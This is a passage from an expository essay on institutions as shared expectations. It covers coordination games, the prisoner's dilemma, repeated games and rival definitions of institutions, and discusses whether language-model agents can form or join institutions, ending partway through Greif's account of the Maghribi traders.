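# Institutions as shared expectations, and how AI agents can form and sustain them

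## Games, equilibria and what cooperative AI means by an institution

An institution is a lasting pattern of rules, norms or beliefs that shapes how the members of a group interact. Courts and parliaments are institutions, and so are money and the habit of driving on one side of the road. One tradition in economics and philosophy explains all of them by shared expectations, which are beliefs that most members of a group hold about how the others will act and what the others expect. The pattern lasts because acting on these expectations confirms them. For example, a shopkeeper accepts a banknote because she expects her suppliers to accept it, and each time she does so, her customers have a little more reason to expect the same next week.

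Cooperative AI is the study of how AI systems can achieve joint gains with each other and with people. Its researchers have used the idea of institutions as shared expectations to ask how groups of artificial agents could be governed at all. Most of their vocabulary comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In game theory, an "agent" is anything that chooses, such as a person, a firm or a program.

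### Two games

Two drivers approaching each other on a narrow road face a coordination game. Each has to keep left or keep right, and neither cares which, as long as both do the same. In the version that the philosopher David Lewis used in 1969, and that *Convention for One Thought* (2026) applies to driving, each player receives 1 if the choices match and 0 if they do not.

An equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. The driving game has two obvious ones. If everyone keeps left, a driver who switches to the right has their payoff fall from 1 to 0, and the same holds with the sides reversed. The payoffs favour neither side, so each driver has to predict what the other will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the resulting regress with a couple, Liz and Robert, who have lost each other in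 a department store with four floors. Robert should go to the second floor only if he is confident enough that Liz will go there. She will go only if she expects him to, so he has to judge what she expects him to do, and then what she thinks he expects her to do.

A group that has settled on one answer has a convention, a shared pattern of behaviour that solves a coordination problem and that each member follows because the others do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) points out that eating and sleeping are not conventions, though everybody does them, whereas Americans drive on the right but could as easily have settled on the left. A convention can also form without an agreement, as in David Hume's eighteenth-century example of two men in a rowing boat who fall into the same stroke without discussing it.

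The prisoner's dilemma is harder. Its name comes from a story in which a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers each of them leniency for confessing. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the other suspect, and confessing counts as defecting. With points in place of prison terms (more is better), and agent A's payoff first in each cell, the game looks like this:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
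|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Defecting is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both defect and get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would get by cooperating. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, because an agent that cooperates can always gain by switching to defection, by 2 if the other agent cooperates and by 1 if it defects.

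Any game with the same ranking of the four payoffs has the same structure, whatever the exact figures. A good deal of ordinary trade has this structure. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Bill has a blue cap and would prefer Rose's red one, Rose would prefer Bill's blue one, and each would most like to have both. Whatever the other does, each is better off keeping their own cap. In the general case, which game theorists call a social dilemma, each agent gains by not cooperating, though all would be better off if all cooperated.

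### Repetition and common knowledge

Much changes if the same agents meet again and remember what happened. In a repeated game they play the same game round after round, and a strategy becomes a plan for responding to the past. Take an agent who cooperates until the other side defects and then defects forever. Defecting against this agent brings 5 in place of 3, a gain of 2, but in every later round the defector can get no more than 1 where it would have had 3. If further rounds are likely enough, the single gain is not worth it, and two agents who both play this way are in equilibrium. (Taking turns at exploiting each other would not beat steady cooperation either, since alternating 5 and 0 averages 2.5.)

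In theory, cooperation in the repeated game requires an open end. If both agents know that round 100 is the last, they defect in it because nothing they do there can affect the future. They then have no reason to cooperate in round 99 either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. John Nash distinguished fixed from open-ended repetition in the early 1950s, in comments on an experiment in which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play the game a hundred times. In practice, a known end doesn't make people defect from the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that they behave much the same in long games of fixed and of uncertain length until the last few rounds, which suggests that the argument assumes players are more certain of each other's rationality than anyone is. Experimenters who want cooperation to remain rational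 let chance decide when the game ends. In *CoopEval*, a set of tests of cooperation among language models, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) toss a weighted coin after each round to decide whether there will be another.

Repetition makes cooperation possible but not certain. Always defecting remains an equilibrium of the repeated game, because an agent that expects the others to defect whatever it does has no reason to cooperate. The repeated game therefore has several stable patterns, some much better for the agents than others. As in the driving game, which one they get depends on what they expect of each other.

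Lewis's definition of a convention requires common knowledge, which is stronger than mutual knowledge. Suppose every student in a class knows that the instructor will be late, but each thinks that nobody else knows. The students have mutual knowledge. If one of them says it aloud to the class, it becomes common knowledge, because everyone then knows that everyone knows, and so on without end. Binmore, in *Do Conventions Need to Be Common Knowledge?* (2008), notes that on the standard formal account almost nothing can become common knowledge in a large society, yet large societies are full of conventions. A shared expectation needs only something looser. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) mentions versions in which a high degree of confidence replaces knowledge, or in which two or three levels of "knowing that others know" are enough.

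### Where institutions enter

Dafoe and colleagues wrote their paper to mark out cooperative AI as a field. They define it as AI research aimed at helping individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. It takes the agents' basic preferences as given, unlike AI alignment, which aims to make a machine's aims match what its user intends. They describe alignment as a "vertical" problem, between a person in charge and a machine that serves them, and cooperation as a "horizontal" one, between parties whose interests all count. This difference matters because two assistants could each serve their own user faithfully and still end up with 1 point each in the prisoner's dilemma.

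Cooperation is impossible only when one player's gain is always the other's loss, and such games are rarer than the attention given to chess and poker might suggest. There are 144 distinct games for two players with two options each, counting only differences in how the players rank the outcomes, and in the vast majority the players have some interest in common.

Agents need different things to realise their shared interest, depending on the game. Sometimes they need *understanding*. A researcher who would happily work on either of two problems, as long as it is with a colleague, may pick the wrong one because he doesn't know which the colleague prefers. Sometimes they need *communication*. If a driver announces "left", the other driver can believe it, because the first then has every reason to keep left. But communication helps less where interests conflict. When two drivers head straight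 for each other and each wants the other to swerve, one can declare that she will not turn, and the other can pretend not to have heard.

In the prisoner's dilemma, both sides already know everything relevant, and either can break a promise to cooperate without penalty. Commitment would help. If A could bind itself to cooperate exactly when B does, B would get 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it would cooperate. But B has to believe the commitment, which is hard to arrange. The paper introduces institutions here, as the additional social structure that understanding, communication and commitment often require. Agents might repeat the game or link it to other games, as states do when they bundle trade disputes together in the World Trade Organization. They might also change the payoffs from outside, or make promises binding through contracts. Even repetition requires suitable expectations.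 The paper's example is tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other's last move, which reinforces itself when agents expect it of one another.

Their account of institutions has three steps. Where interests coincide, conventions are enough, because nobody gains by breaking them. Where motives are mixed, the pattern of behaviour also needs norms, which members of the group maintain by rewarding those who follow them and imposing sanctions on those who do not. With the payoffs above, if the rest of the group takes 3 points from anyone who defects, a lone defector ends up with 2 instead of 5, which is less than the 3 for cooperating. Defecting against another defector yields minus 2, which is less than the 0 for cooperating. Cooperation is now better in both cases, provided that somebody actually takes the points. The third step is more elaborate and formal arrangements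 that allocate roles, responsibilities, power and resources, such as a traffic police force with a budget and officers authorised to issue fines.

In everyday speech, "institution" mostly means the thick kind, but Dafoe and colleagues use it for all three. They define it broadly, as a system of beliefs, norms or rules that sets the "rules of the game", so they don't address the long dispute about which of these an institution fundamentally is. Many real cases are also less tidy than the steps suggest. For example, two firms that need a common data format both want to match, but each would rather the other switched, so even this simple convention involves a conflict.

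### Who enforces the rule

The same paper distinguishes institutions by where authority lies. A decentralised institution has no single trusted party that decides for the group. It grows out of the agents' dealings with each other, and they enforce it themselves. In a centralised institution, some authority can set the rules and constrain what participants do. An institution can move from one form to the other. Driving on one side of the road was a habit before it was a law, and file-sharing networks are a more recent example. At first, users refuse to share files with people who share nothing themselves. This informal rule works only as long as users notice who contributes and act on it. The network's designers can later write the rule into the software, which then gives slower service to anyone who contributes too little. Users no longer have to monitor each other or refuse anyone, but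 they now depend on whoever controls the software.

*Cooperative Infrastructure*, a course by the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes decentralised sanctioning as a crowd-sourced version of the punishment in a repeated game, in which any member of the group can punish a defector, not just the agent that was harmed. Central design requires someone with enough control over the environment to set the rules, and that party may not want to promote cooperation. The two approaches can be combined. For instance, a government could issue verifiable identities to AI agents and leave it to the agents to avoid those with no identity or a bad record.

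### Agents with different owners

Most of the recent experiments concern language-model agents. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, takes in text and produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by running it in a loop. In the loop described in *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), the agent receives an instruction, observes its surroundings, reasons about the next step, acts through a tool and uses the result in its next decision. An agent booking a train might read a timetable page, click on a departure, find it full and try the next one. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) sorts thirty such systems by how people use them into twelve chat applications with tools (such as Claude Code), five systems that mainly operate a browser (such as ChatGPT Atlas) and thirteen platforms for automating business tasks (such as Microsoft Copilot Studio).

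Language-model agents are useful for studying institutions in large part because they are general. Earlier game-playing programs could handle only the setting they were built for, but a language-model agent can read the description of an unfamiliar game, or a rule in plain English, and act on it.

These agents increasingly work for separate people and organisations, as *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) observes, and their owners deploy them in the same settings. In June 2026 Mastercard launched a service that lets agents complete transactions with each other, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other* (2026). Developers are also building shared infrastructure for agents. Deutscher (2026), in *Agentic AI Foundation adds four more open-source AI tools*, reported in October on the growth of one shared collection of agent software. A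 month later, PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026) reported that rival AI firms were writing protocols so that their agents could communicate.

A protocol like this is close to a pure convention, since each firm benefits from using what the others use. That makes it likely to last, and Dafoe and colleagues warned in 2020 that early deployments could lock in poor equilibria. But a common message format only solves the driving game, and doesn't give an agent any reason to keep its promises to a stranger's agent.

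Tewolde and colleagues had six recent language models play four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma, and all the models defected every time in the one-shot versions. The models mostly justified their choices by their own payoff, so the result may show little more than competent play of a game whose only equilibrium is bad. An owner should still expect this behavior from a capable agent with selfish instructions. Developers can train or prompt a model to be kinder, but this does not protect anyone from the agents of an owner who has not done so. For this reason, Tewolde and colleagues change the game instead of the players.

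It is an open question how far human institutions can serve as models for AI agents. Gurney (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, argues that familiar institutions suit agents whose minds are private, who have to learn skills because they cannot copy them, and who each persist as one person. Software need not share any of these limits, so Gurney treats the known institutions as a small sample from a larger space. Persistence matters for expectations because a threat to punish a defection next time works only if the same agent comes back. An owner may be able to delete an agent with a bad record and start a fresh copy under another name.

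## Defining institutions by rules, by equilibria and by shared beliefs

Dafoe and colleagues count beliefs, norms and rules as institutions. Economists and philosophers have argued for decades about which of these is basic. The answer affects whether a designer would have to give a group of AI agents a text to obey, payoffs that make obedience worthwhile, or some way of coming to expect the same thing. Rules of the road are a convenient test because most authors in the dispute use them as an example.

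### Rules and the people who enforce them

The most widely quoted definition comes from a 1990 book by the economist Douglass North, which describes institutions as the "rules of the game" in a society, or "the humanly devised constraints that shape human interaction". North included both formal rules that the state enforces, such as constitutions and statutes, and informal constraints that members of a group enforce on each other, such as codes of conduct. By this definition, the institution on an American road is the traffic code, including the requirement to keep right and the speed limit.

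The definition suits much of what economists want to explain. For example, property rights encourage people to invest, and bankruptcy rules reduce uncertainty when a firm fails. It also suits policy, because legislators can change a rule by voting on it. But legislators can also pass rules that nobody follows. *Institutions, rules, and equilibria* (Hindriks and Guala, 2015) mentions a French law of 1799 that forbade women to wear trousers. It was still formally in force in 2010, when French politicians proposed to repeal it, though no one had tried to enforce it for a long time.

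Speed limits are a harder case, because drivers know about them and the police enforce them to some extent. The legal limit on highways in Massachusetts is 65 miles per hour. The economists Greif and Kingston (2011), in *Institutions*, point out that the police there sometimes stop cars going 85 but never cars going 68. They argue that saying drivers follow an "informal rule" of about 75 instead only names the behaviour that needs explaining. Nobody has written the informal rule down, so an observer has to infer it from how people drive and can't then use it to explain why they drive that way.

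A better explanation includes the officers' reasons. It would be pointless for them to fine everyone who drives at 67, so they concentrate on the worst offenders, and drivers stay below the speed at which they expect a fine. What each side does makes sense given what the other does. North knew that enforcement matters, but he treated it as separate from the content of the rules and as a cost that a society has to bear, so his account doesn't explain why the enforcers do their job.

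The gap is hard to close by adding more rules. In the economist Yoram Barzel's 2002 theory of the state, people who set up a ruler to keep order first create a way to overthrow him if he turns on them. Barzel acknowledges that he simply assumes these arrangements work. As Greif and Kingston observe, this moves the enforcement problem back one level, since people must still want to join the uprising.

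### Institutions as equilibria

The alternative is to treat the enforcers as players in the game. North takes the rules as given and looks for the equilibria that arise among people who follow them. Shepsle (2016), in *The Rules of the Game*, contrasts this with the approach of Andrew Schotter and Randall Calvert, who treat the rules as part of a larger equilibrium. Schotter and Calvert started from Lewis's definition of a convention, which section 1 mentioned only for its requirement of common knowledge.

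Lewis considers a population whose members keep facing the same kind of situation, such as two cars approaching each other. A regularity in their behaviour, such as keeping right, is a convention if:

- almost everyone conforms to it;
- almost everyone expects almost everyone else to conform;
- almost everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
- almost everyone prefers that any one more person conform, provided that almost everyone else does;
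- there is an alternative, such as keeping left, about which they would have the same preference if almost everyone followed that instead;
- all of this is common knowledge among them.

Equilibrium does not require people to prefer that *others* conform. A driver has no reason to switch sides of the road herself, and she also wants nobody else to switch, because a car on the wrong side endangers her. Two defectors in the prisoner's dilemma are also in equilibrium, but each would prefer the other to cooperate.

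In 1981, Schotter extended the approach from conventions to institutions in general. He defined institutions as regularities in behaviour that all members of a society agree to, and described them as equilibria. Calvert went further in 1995 and wrote that there is "no separate animal that we can identify as an institution", only rational behaviour that depends on what people expect of each other.

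Greif and Kingston show what this adds to North's account with a hypothetical law that requires women to drive on the right and men on the left. Men and women who obeyed it would drive toward each other on the same side of the road. Each driver would therefore have reason to use whichever side most others used, whatever the law required, and nobody would expect the law to last. A law requiring everyone to keep right lasts because a driver who expects others to obey it wants to obey it too.

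The equilibrium definition is too broad, however. Hodgson (2015), in *On defining institutions*, notes that physicists and chemists also study equilibria, and that a stable market price is not an institution even if the market is. He also thinks it a mistake to define anything by what it does, since a bird is still a bird when it isn't flying. Hodgson (2006), in *What Are Institutions?*, argues that the British monarchy still exists when the whole royal family is asleep and no ceremony is taking place, because it keeps the powers that make it an institution.

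Hodgson, an economist, therefore goes back to rules, but defines them more strictly than North does. He defines institutions as systems of established and prevalent social rules that structure social interactions. In his account, a rule is a disposition to do Y in circumstances X, which people acquire from their society rather than their genes. People must be able in principle to put the rule into words, and breaking it must raise a question of right and wrong. A law that everyone ignores is not a rule in this sense, because it has not become customary. He argues that rules work because people build shared habits around them.

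Hodgson grants that equilibria may be vital for understanding how institutions work, but denies that they belong in the definition. The separation is reasonable, but equilibria still matter for whether a law becomes a rule. If that happens only once people follow the law as a matter of course, it depends on whether they will have reason to keep following it. His example of the sleeping monarchy is also more damaging to a definition based on behaviour than to one based on expectations, because people still expect things of the king while he sleeps.

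### Institutions as shared beliefs

Drivers in Britain and the United States have similar cars and are equally keen to avoid collisions, but they drive on different sides of the road because they expect different things of other drivers. In a 2001 book, the economist Masahiko Aoki defined an institution as a self-sustaining system of shared beliefs about how people play the game. Slides on this approach from RIETI, a Japanese research institute that Aoki once headed, give lifetime employment as an example. A RIETI column adds that Japanese court precedents made arbitrary dismissal illegal, but that the courts were following an existing general perception.

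Such beliefs summarise how other people behave. No driver knows every other driver's plans, or needs to, because "people here keep right" is enough. Aoki (2015) later gave more weight to the form of the summary, arguing in *Why is the equilibrium notion essential for a unified institutional theory?* that institutions are linguistic representations, meaning rules and ideas, that summarise how people are actually playing and so let each player form a belief about it.

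In a 2006 book, Greif combined several of these elements by defining an institution as a system of rules, beliefs, norms and organisations that jointly generate a regularity of behaviour. On the road, this would include the traffic code, drivers' expectations of each other and of the police, their consciences, and the highway patrol. Each driver has to take these elements as given, although drivers collectively produce them.

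Greif sets three conditions for such a system to last. What people observe has to confirm their beliefs, newcomers have to learn those beliefs, and the results must not gradually weaken anyone's reasons to conform. A successful institution can fail the last condition. At the medieval Champagne fairs, merchants could trust strangers because each merchant's home community answered for his conduct. This system increased trade so much that pressure grew to replace it with state enforcement.

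Greif's study of medieval Genoa shows how this approach explains the enforcer's behavior. Two rival clans wasted large resources defending themselves from each other, so they agreed to invite an outsider, the *podestà*, to govern the city. He was strong enough to tip the balance between the clans but too weak to impose his will on them. The arrangement barred him and his family from Genoese society and politics so that he would not side with either clan. He also had his own reason to remain neutral, because a victorious clan would no longer have needed him. Greif's explanation thus includes the ruler's motives, which Barzel had to assume.

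Written rules still have a function in this view. Greif and Kingston interpret a new law as an attempt to change many people's expectations at once and to convince them that others' expectations are changing too. The law can succeed only if people would want to follow it once they expected others to, and if it depends on things they can observe. For example, drivers can't follow a law to give way to pedestrians over seventy if they can't tell who is over seventy.

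### A traffic light and a field

Hindriks and Guala turned this combination of rules and equilibria into a definition, with the help of a concept that the game theorist Robert Aumann had introduced in 1974. Suppose two cars reach a crossroads at the same time, and each can cross or wait. A crash is the worst result, and crossing while the other waits is the best. With A's payoff first:

| | B crosses | B waits |
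|---|---|---|
| **A crosses** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **A waits** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

In each of the two simple equilibria, one car crosses while the other waits. But the drivers can't tell which of them should wait. They could each cross with probability one half, which is also an equilibrium, but then they crash a quarter of the time. Each averages (0 + 2 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 1 point, which is no better than always waiting.

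Suppose a traffic light now shows green to one driver and red to the other, with each equally likely to get green. A driver who sees green expects the other to wait, so crossing brings 2 and waiting brings 1. A driver who sees red expects the other to cross, so waiting brings 1 and crossing brings 0. Neither gains by ignoring the light, and if both follow it, they never crash and each averages 1.5. In a correlated equilibrium like this one, agents act on linked signals, and no agent gains by departing from its signal while the others follow theirs. The light works because each driver expects the other to act on it, not because it can physically stop a car.

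Hindriks and Guala use the same payoffs for two people who could each use a piece of land but will fight if both use it. Any event that both can observe, such as who got there first, can take the place of the light. "Use the land if you were there first, and otherwise leave it alone" is a correlated equilibrium, and it also gives each person an average of 1.5 if both are equally likely to arrive first. They call the result property\*, with a star because real property involves more than a right to use something.

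On their definition, an institution is a set of rules in equilibrium. The agents must face a coordination problem with more than one equilibrium, make their actions depend on a common signal, and represent their strategies in symbols, as rules. Mutual defection in a single prisoner's dilemma is not an institution, because it is the only equilibrium and each player would defect whatever the other did. Cooperation in the repeated game could be one, since that game has several equilibria.

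Hindriks and Guala are less convincing on the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. They deny that hunting hares could be an institution, because a hare hunter is sure of a meal whatever the other does. But hunting hares is the better choice only for someone who doubts that the other will turn up for the stag. Villagers who all expect each other to hunt hares also share an expectation, and they confirm it by hunting hares themselves.

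Requiring symbols excludes animals. Male speckled wood butterflies wait for females in patches of sunlight on the forest floor. When a second male enters an occupied patch, the two skirmish briefly and the intruder nearly always leaves. This is the same first-come equilibrium as in the land example. But the butterflies can respond only to this one signal and cannot invent another equilibrium, whereas people can represent a situation to themselves and adopt a different rule for it.

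The economist Robert Sugden, in *On 'common-sense ontology'*, doubts that the line belongs there and sees no reason why a scientific concept should match what people ordinarily call an institution. His own explanation of conventions requires animals that learn from reward and punishment and that catch fear and distress from each other. Any species that learns in this way could solve new coordination problems, as songbirds perhaps do with their songs. Hindriks and Guala (2015), in *Understanding institutions*, reply that they have no prior commitment to human exceptionalism and that simple rules of precedence lie on a continuum with property and money, which makes the boundary look like a matter of degree.

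Binmore (2015), in *Institutions, rules and equilibria*, also regards Lewis's theory as fundamental, but thinks it should use ordinary rather than correlated equilibrium. The choice matters little, because a correlated equilibrium becomes an ordinary one if the signals are counted as part of the game.

### Rules that create something new

The philosopher John Searle thinks all of these definitions miss what institutions are, because they describe how people choose among actions that are already open to them. *What Is an Institution?* (Searle 2007) defines an institution as any collectively accepted system of rules that enables people to create institutional facts. The rules typically have the form "X counts as Y in C". For example, certain pieces of paper (X) count as money (Y) in the United States (C). Searle calls such rules constitutive, in contrast to regulative rules, which tell people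 to do something.

Searle (2015), in *Status functions and institutional facts*, compares a banknote with a knife. A knife cuts because of its physical structure, but people can buy things with a banknote only because they collectively accept it as money. Such a status carries rights, duties and permissions, which give people reasons to act that don't depend on what they want. By this standard, private property, marriage and promises are institutions. Driving on the right is not, although the law requires it, because the rule only regulates driving, which people would do anyway, and gives nobody a new status.

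Hindriks and Guala argue that constitutive rules are regulative rules with an added term. Their example is the rule that whoever first occupies a piece of land has the right to its exclusive use. They split this rule in two by introducing the term "property". If a person first occupies a piece of land, it is her property, and if land is someone's property, she has the right to its exclusive use. Together, the two rules allow and forbid exactly what the original did. The word "property" saves effort, especially where many rules attach to the same status, but people could manage without it. Hindriks and Guala add that Searle would have to deny that etiquette is an institution, since he regards its rules as regulative.

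Searle replies that Hindriks and Guala bring in the word "right" without justification. The strategies in their game only tell each player when to use the land and when to leave it, and no collection of such instructions amounts to a right. An owner with a right to her field doesn't have to do anything with it. He makes the same point with promises. Someone who has made a promise has a reason to keep it even if most other people break theirs, whereas a driver's only reason to drive on the right, leaving the law aside, is that everyone else does.

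Searle is correct that the strategies alone contain no rights, and Hindriks and Guala accept that a satisfactory theory must leave room for whatever enables people to override selfish desires. But Searle's example of promising also shows why expectations matter, because he agrees with Kant that promising would disappear if everybody broke every promise. Even if a person's reason to keep her word has nothing to do with what others do, the practice that lets her give her word depends entirely on them.

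The claim that rules create new actions is stronger. Hodgson points out that a constraint can create new choices, as the rules of a language allow people to communicate. Hindriks and Guala can account for part of this. Their first-come rule divides the benefits equally over time, which neither "always use" nor "always leave" could do. But the players still have the same two moves. Nobody can castle without the rules of chess, or sell a share in a company without company law, so an analysis that begins with a fixed list of moves has already assumed some institutions.

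### What members believe about each other

In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri brought some of this sense of obligation into an account based on expectations. On her definition, a social norm exists in a group if enough members know of a rule and prefer to follow it when they hold two expectations. The empirical expectation is that enough others follow the rule. The normative expectation is that enough others think one ought to follow it, and may punish those who don't.

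When two lanes of traffic merge into one, a driver would save time by racing to the front of the lane that is closing. She waits her turn if she believes that most drivers do so and would think badly of her for pushing in. If she sees everyone else pushing in, she stops waiting. Keeping right requires only the empirical expectation, because even a driver who doesn't care what others think wants to avoid a crash. A driver who would wait her turn whatever others did or thought is following a moral rule of her own, which Bicchieri distinguishes from a social norm. Bicchieri also allows that a norm can exist while nobody follows it, if people have the conditional preference but have lost the expectations.

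People can be wrong about what others think. In an office, for example, everyone might stay until seven because each person believes that the others disapprove of leaving at five, when in fact nobody minds. Social psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Staying late in this office is not a convention in Lewis's sense, since people who misjudge each other's preferences cannot have common knowledge of them. Bicchieri's definition does cover the practice, because it requires only that members hold the beliefs, not that the beliefs are true. Greif's condition that outcomes confirm beliefs can also hold, since everyone expects the others to stay and every evening they do. Because nobody leaves early, they don't find out that the others wouldn't mind.

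Hindriks and Guala likewise do not claim that coordination requires common knowledge. The looser definitions seem more useful here, since the late evenings in this office could go on for years. They also help explain why such a pattern is fragile. If one person says at a meeting that she would happily go home at five, and the others agree, the reason for staying disappears. By contrast, no announcement about what drivers privately prefer would make it safe to drive on the left.

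### Which artificial agents could be members

North's definition requires only that a member be subject to the rules. A self-driving car whose software always keeps it on the right meets this requirement. But the phrase "humanly devised", taken literally, excludes rules that AI agents make for each other, so the definition would need a small amendment to cover them.

The same car does not meet Lewis's conditions, because it has no expectations about which side others will use. It would keep right in Britain too, so it resembles the butterfly more than the human driver. It can still help sustain the convention, because people who meet such cars have one more reason to expect oncoming traffic to keep right. An artificial agent can therefore support other members' expectations without having any of its own.

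Sugden's version requires much less sophistication than it might seem to. A simple program that learns by trial and error which side of the road is safer, and would change sides if the traffic did, meets most of his requirements, though it lacks the capacity to share another's distress. Whether such a program has "beliefs" depends on how strictly one uses the word. If a belief is a state that predicts what others will do and guides action accordingly, many programs have beliefs. Common knowledge is a stricter requirement, which large human societies may not meet either.

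Language-model agents come closer than earlier programs to the symbolic representation that Hindriks and Guala require, because they can read a rule, restate it, and work with a different rule the next day. But Hindriks and Guala also require the rule to guide the agent's behaviour, so a model that can state the speed limit but ignores it when driving meets only half the requirement. Hodgson's requirement of shared habits raises a related doubt, because an agent that follows a rule only while the instruction is in its context has not acquired a habit. A disposition acquired in training is a better candidate for a habit in Hodgson's sense.

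Bicchieri's definition depends on how an agent responds to others, so an experimenter can test whether an agent meets it by changing what the agent learns about others' behaviour and opinions and seeing whether its own behaviour changes. An agent trained to obey a rule in all circumstances would comply perfectly but lack the conditional preference that the definition requires. Its owner may want that, but the agent would also keep following the rule after everyone else had moved to a better one.

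Searle has the strictest requirements for members of an institution. They must collectively accept statuses and recognise obligations that go against their desires. He has also argued since 1980 that running a program is not enough for understanding anything, so on his view language-model agents could hardly be members. They could still have a place in human institutions, because something can have a status without accepting it, as a banknote does. If people accept that an agent's click counts as a purchase by its owner, the agent can buy a train ticket, and the owner is obliged to pay.

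## How expectations keep agents to a rule

Under most of the definitions above, a rule lasts only if members have reason to follow it. When following the rule leaves an agent worse off today, its reason to comply is often that it expects others to treat it worse later if it doesn't. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, we can calculate exactly how much the future has to matter for this expectation to keep agents following the rule.

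### How much the future has to count

Suppose two agents repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma from section 1, where each earns 3 if both cooperate, each earns 1 if both defect, and a lone defector earns 5. Each agent cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever, a strategy called grim trigger.

Let d be the weight an agent puts on the next round relative to the current one. It is the chance of another round multiplied by the agent's patience. If another round is 90 percent likely and the agent values a point in it at 95 percent of a point now, d is 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. For a perfectly patient agent, d equals the chance of another round.

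A point two rounds from now counts d × d, a point three rounds from now counts d × d × d, and so on. An agent that keeps cooperating therefore expects

3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3/(1 − d).

An agent that defects now gets 5 at once and then 1 in every later round, which is worth

5 + d + d² + … = 5 + d/(1 − d).

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if 3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + d/(1 − d). Multiplying both sides by 1 − d gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4d, so d must be at least 0.5.

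| Weight on the next round (d) | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5 | 5.67 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 15 | 9 |

Planning to defect later doesn't help either, because the agent faces the same comparison in round 20 as in round 1.

The threat is credible in one sense. If A expects B to defect forever, A does better by defecting too, since it gets 1 instead of 0, and the same is true for B. But both would prefer to forgive each other and start again, and an agent that expects quick forgiveness has little reason to fear punishment. Permanent punishment also works badly if agents sometimes misread each other's moves, because one mistake would end cooperation for good. Agents could instead punish a defection by defecting for two rounds and then cooperating again. A defector would then gain 2 now and lose 2 in each of the next two rounds, so this milder punishment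 deters defection only if d + d² is at least 1. That requires d to be at least about 0.62, so the agents must care more about the future than they would need to under permanent punishment.

### Many patterns can last

In the same way, agents can sustain patterns other than cooperation in every round. Suppose that A defects in every third round while B always cooperates. A averages (3 + 3 + 5)/3, or about 3.67 points, and B averages (3 + 3 + 0)/3 = 2. The pattern favors A, but if B expects any refusal to lead to permanent mutual defection, it can expect to average only 1 by refusing. With d at 0.8, neither agent gains by departing from the pattern at any point in the cycle.

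The general result is called the folk theorem because game theorists knew it in the 1950s before anyone had published it. Roughly, if agents can observe what the others did and care enough about the future, they can sustain almost any pattern of play that gives each of them a higher average payoff than it could guarantee itself if all the others worked against it. In this game, an agent can guarantee itself 1 by defecting, so steady cooperation qualifies, and so do taking turns and the lopsided arrangement above.

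Which of these patterns a group ends up with depends on what its members expect of each other. If B expects A to insist on its privilege, B will accept it, so A's insistence succeeds. Two other agents with the same payoffs as A and B might expect equal treatment and get it.

### Beliefs about what never happens

When both agents cooperate in every round, neither carries out its threat. A keeps cooperating because of what it believes would happen after a violation. This belief is called an off-path expectation, and nobody tests it while everyone complies.

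Suppose A isn't sure that B would retaliate. A thinks B plays grim trigger with probability q, and otherwise would keep cooperating whatever A did. If A defects, it gets 5 now, then 1 per round if B retaliates or 5 per round if B doesn't. Its expected payoff in each later round is q + 5(1 − q), or 5 − 4q. If 5 − 4q replaces the 1 in the earlier calculation, A does at least as well by cooperating when 3 ≥ 5 − 4dq, which means d × q must be at least 0.5. An agent with d at 0.8 cooperates only if it thinks retaliation is at least 62.5 percent likely.

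As long as A cooperates, it can't learn whether q, its estimate of B's readiness to retaliate, is right. B may be bluffing, and the bluff can keep A cooperating indefinitely. The workers in section 2 who stayed in the office until seven were in a similar position. If A instead underestimates B's readiness to retaliate, it will defect and end cooperation that both would have preferred to keep.

An outside observer has the same difficulty. A group whose members never cheat because they fear punishment leaves no record of punishment, and neither does a group whose members are simply honest. Historians therefore need evidence beyond good behaviour to show that a threat stopped people from cheating. This problem is central to a long dispute about a group of medieval merchants.

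### The Maghribi traders

A merchant in eleventh-century Egypt who sent pepper to Sicily depended on an agent there to sell it. The agent could disappear with the goods, report a lower price than he had received, or neglect the business, and the merchant was too far away to check. Avner Greif studied how the Maghribi traders dealt with this problem. They were Jewish merchants with North African roots who traded across the Muslim Mediterranean. Their letters survive because a synagogue in Fustat, now part of Cairo, stored old papers that might contain the name of God.

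Greif (1993) argued in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* that the traders formed a coalition, held together by shared expectations and a steady flow of news. Members hired each other as agents and expected the whole group to shun an agent who had cheated any of them. An agent who cheated therefore stood to lose much more than one employer. This mattered because working relationships often ended for reasons unrelated to cheating, such as a bankruptcy or a shift in trade, so the prospect of more work from one merchant might not have kept an agent honest.

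In Greif's model, merchants will turn away a capable agent who has cheated somebody else if everyone expects that nobody will hire a cheater. Greif calls this expectation "collectivist". A cheater who is hired anyway knows that no other job will follow this one, so he has less to lose by stealing than an agent with a clean record. The merchant would have to pay him more to keep him honest, so it is cheaper to hire someone else. This is true even though nobody punishes a merchant who hires a known cheater, and a past theft doesn't reveal a bad character, since all agents in the model are equally likely to cheat if it pays.

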